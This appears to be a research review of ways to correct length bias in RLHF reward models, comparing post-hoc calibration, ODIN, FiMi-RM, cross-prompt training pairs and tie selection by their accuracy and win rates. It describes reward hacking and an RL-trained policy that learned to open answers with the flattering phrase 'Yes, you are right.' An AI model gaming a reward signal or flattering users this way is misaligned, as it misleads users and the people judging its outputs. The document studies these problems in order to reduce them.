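Attempted repairs suggest that many reward models had learned a good deal about quality but gave length too much weight. A correction based only on an answer's length often brings their rankings closer to people's. The repairs provide much less evidence about why the models gave length too much weight.

A repair can test what caused the problem. If adjusting a trained model's scores for length improves agreement with people, the scores already contained more information about quality than the rankings showed. If only new training pairs help, the original labels probably did not separate length from quality. If a repair lowers accuracy, length was helping to predict what people would choose.

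### Subtracting the effect of length from finished scores

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model without retraining it. They treat each reward as the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take many scored answers and find the average reward at each length. Then

corrected margin = original margin − (average reward at A's length − average reward at B's length)

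Few answers have exactly the same length, so the main version uses local regression, which fits a straight line through the rewards of answers with similar lengths.

They tested this on 33 reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard of August 2024. Local regression raised the average score by 2.93 points, a plain penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.18, and the two together raised it by 3.11. With both, one model gained 9.2 points and the worst-affected model lost about one. Local regression alone cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. A similar correction for headers, lists and bold text added 1.86 points.

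The correction ignores content, so the gain must come from information already in the scores. But the better answer is the shorter one in 60% of RewardBench pairs, whereas in most preference datasets it is more often the longer one. Even a reward model that reproduced its training labels perfectly could therefore do better on RewardBench after a shift towards shorter answers. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by a constant, the best constant was 1.4, which more than removes the correlation with length and so penalises longer answers. The gain shows that the models favoured length more than RewardBench does, but not that they favoured it more than their own training labels did.

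The corrected rewards also produced better policies. When FsfairX labeled the training pairs for Llama-3-8B, the trained model's length-controlled win rate was 41.8% with the original rewards and 51.4% with the corrected ones. Its average score on eight standard benchmarks fell from 62.7 to 60.5 with the original rewards, but only to 61.9 with the corrected ones.

### A test on pairs like the training data

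To compare a reward model with its own labels, a researcher needs new pairs from the same source. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports a test on such pairs. The researchers trained reward models on 30,000 pairs of Anthropic dialogues and tested them on about 5,000 others, in which people had chosen the longer answer 58% of the time. They compared ordinary training against a length penalty and against two methods that change the training itself.

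*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward model with two outputs that jointly predict people's choices. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other.

The other method, FiMi-RM, dates from 2025 and allows for a curved relationship between length and reward. It starts from an ordinary reward model and trains a small second network to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then continues to learn from the labels, with a penalty if its rewards correlate with those predictions. The two networks take turns training.

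The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Starting model and method | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where people chose the longer answer | Accuracy where people chose the shorter answer | Longer answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% |
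| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% |
| Gemma2-9B, ordinary | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | about 69% |
| Gemma2-9B, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | about 66% |
| Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | about 63% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | about 54% |

The ordinary models scored the longer answer higher in 65% and 69% of pairs, compared with 58% in the labels, but a calibrated model could also show this gap.

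The length penalty provides better evidence. If the researchers applied it to the finished scores, it could only reverse pairs in which the longer answer had scored higher. People had chosen the shorter answer in about 62% of the reversed pairs for Qwen and about two thirds for Gemma. If the models had been calibrated, people would have chosen the longer answer in at least half of these pairs. These reward models therefore seem to have exaggerated length relative to labels from the same source. The exaggeration was modest, since correcting it raised accuracy by less than one point. Each figure also seems to come from a single training run, and the models may have overweighted something that accompanies length, such as the number of examples in an answer, rather than length itself.

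FiMi-RM's fitted curve of reward against length rises almost linearly up to about 100 tokens and then flattens. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little among short answers and too much among long ones. But an extra sentence is also most likely to add something useful when an answer is short, so the curve may partly reflect quality.

### Pairing answers with the wrong prompt

Singhal and colleagues (2023) added training pairs in which the rejected answer was one that people had preferred for a different prompt. This reduced the correlations between reward and length on their three datasets from a range of 0.55 to 0.72 to values of 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43. Accuracy stayed the same or rose, whereas length balancing had lowered it on all three datasets.

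In the added pairs, the same kinds of answers appear on both sides, so length can't predict the winner, but relevance to the prompt can and is easy to learn. Suppose a model gives relevant answers a margin of 5 over irrelevant ones and longer answers a margin of 1 over shorter ones. An added pair then lowers the weight on length only about a thirtieth as strongly as a tie would. This may be why the correlations stayed well above zero.

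*RRM* (2024) extended the idea by combining each prompt's two answers with four answers to other prompts, which gave 14 new pairs per prompt. The researchers labeled a relevant answer as better than an irrelevant one, and two irrelevant answers as tied. Most of these pairs were too easy to be useful, so they scored a random half with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

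| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Chat Hard | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| Reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Average | 80.6% | 84.2% |

The researchers suggest that features such as length affect mathematics and code less, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it got worse. Treating all irrelevant answers as equally bad may also teach the model to ignore strengths that don't depend on the prompt, such as valid steps in an argument.

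Policies trained with DPO on the new model's choices had a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary model and 48.3% for ODIN. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only to 51.7%, so the comparisons between relevant and irrelevant answers produced most of the gain.

*RRM* claims that the added pairs remove any effect of such features on the label. But a reward model could fit every added pair by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score, and still favour length among relevant ones. The improvement suggests the ordinary model had learned some preferences that did not depend on the prompt, but it does not rule out a preference for length in the original labels.

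### Making the reward independent of a feature

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by length and penalises differences in the distribution of rewards between groups, a method it calls causal regularisation. One version compares all answers together. The conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones, so it still allows chosen answers to be longer on average.

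The first test was on flattery. In the training pairs, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 92.7% of test prompts. That share fell to 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The 92.7% isn't evidence that the reward model exaggerated the phrase's link to chosen answers, because the policy had already learned the phrase by imitating those answers.

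Their results also show why a fall in accuracy can be misleading. On film reviews in which certain topics predicted a positive rating, the ordinary reward model was about 74% accurate. The unconditional penalty raised accuracy to about 88%, while the conditional one lowered it to about 59%. On Yelp reviews, both penalties raised accuracy above 94%. Since both target the same association, the loss on film reviews was probably due to how training went, not to the removal of useful information.

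Wang and colleagues had reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. As they strengthened the penalty, shorter answers moved up the ranking. They interpret this as less length bias, but a strong enough penalty could also make the model score answers higher just for being short.

### Which ties correct the model?

In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues worked out which ties, or pairs of equally good answers, do most to reduce reliance on spurious features. Under simplifying assumptions, a tie's expected effect is proportional to

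m · tanh(m/2)

where m is the margin that the model gives to one of the tied answers. By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 reduces reliance on spurious features about 12 times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. A developer can therefore choose ties by margin alone, without knowing which features are spurious.

Individual ties can still increase a model's overall reliance on spurious features, because correcting one such feature can shift the weight on others. Some ties did this in simulations with linear models. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 99.8% of ties.

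Moya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on two tasks. One was a version of their earlier hotel task. In the other, the safer of two answers was always better and usually contained more emoji. They reversed the spurious correlation in each task at test time.

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emoji | 59.3% | 68.4% |

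For hotels, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. So few ties could help this much only because the model could already learn from the ordinary pairs what makes a hotel good. *RRM*'s filter had applied a rough version of the same rule, keeping a tie only if the model gave one answer at least a 70% chance of winning.

Selecting by margin is riskier with real answers. If one answer in a supposed tie is actually better, a good reward model will give that pair a large margin, and the method will select it. Training would then teach the model to ignore a real difference. Moya and colleagues avoided this by constructing exact ties, and they leave open how to make reliable ties from natural preference data.

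### Is zero correlation the right target?

Removing all correlation between reward and length can make a reward model penalise length. In the earlier example, labellers ignore length, but the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. A reward model that measures quality perfectly therefore gives the longer answer an average margin of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the longer answer's reward removes this average margin but biases the model against length. The model would then predict that the longer answer wins 51% of the time, although it actually wins 63.9%.

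The dialogue experiment is consistent with this. The length penalty was the most accurate method on Qwen, and ODIN was the most accurate on Gemma. FiMi-RM reduced the preference for longer answers further, but was slightly less accurate than the best method on each model. That loss of accuracy matters little if the labellers' preference for length was itself a mistake. Policies that used FiMi-RM's rewards to choose among eight answers won more often than those that used ordinary rewards, even before any adjustment for length, and their answers were shorter.

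On RewardBench, by contrast, the best correction pushed the correlation between reward and length past zero. The right correlation depends on the prompts and answers, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* acknowledges that it may not be zero, because people often want detail. Some widely used models may already be overcorrected, such as the newer Skywork models that often gave correct solutions lower scores when padding was added.

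### Causes that the repairs cannot separate

The dialogue experiment favours the explanation that training gave length more weight than the labels justified. The gains from pairing answers across prompts suggest that ordinary preference data also does not separate length from quality well enough. A length penalty would help whether the excess weight came from stopping training early, from the chat model that the reward model started as, or from small errors in many cues that accompany length, so its success does not show which of these was the cause. Finding the best penalty for copies of the model saved at different points in training would help to distinguish them. If the best penalty shrinks as training continues, that would point to early stopping.

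No repair can determine from the labels alone that a preference shared by every labeller is spurious. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method can recover the features that matter to every labeller by comparing labellers with different tastes. If one labeller cares about accuracy and length and another cares about accuracy and politeness, the shared feature is accuracy. But if both prefer longer answers for their own sake, the labels can't be used to distinguish length from a real part of quality, and the developer has to decide whether to reward it.
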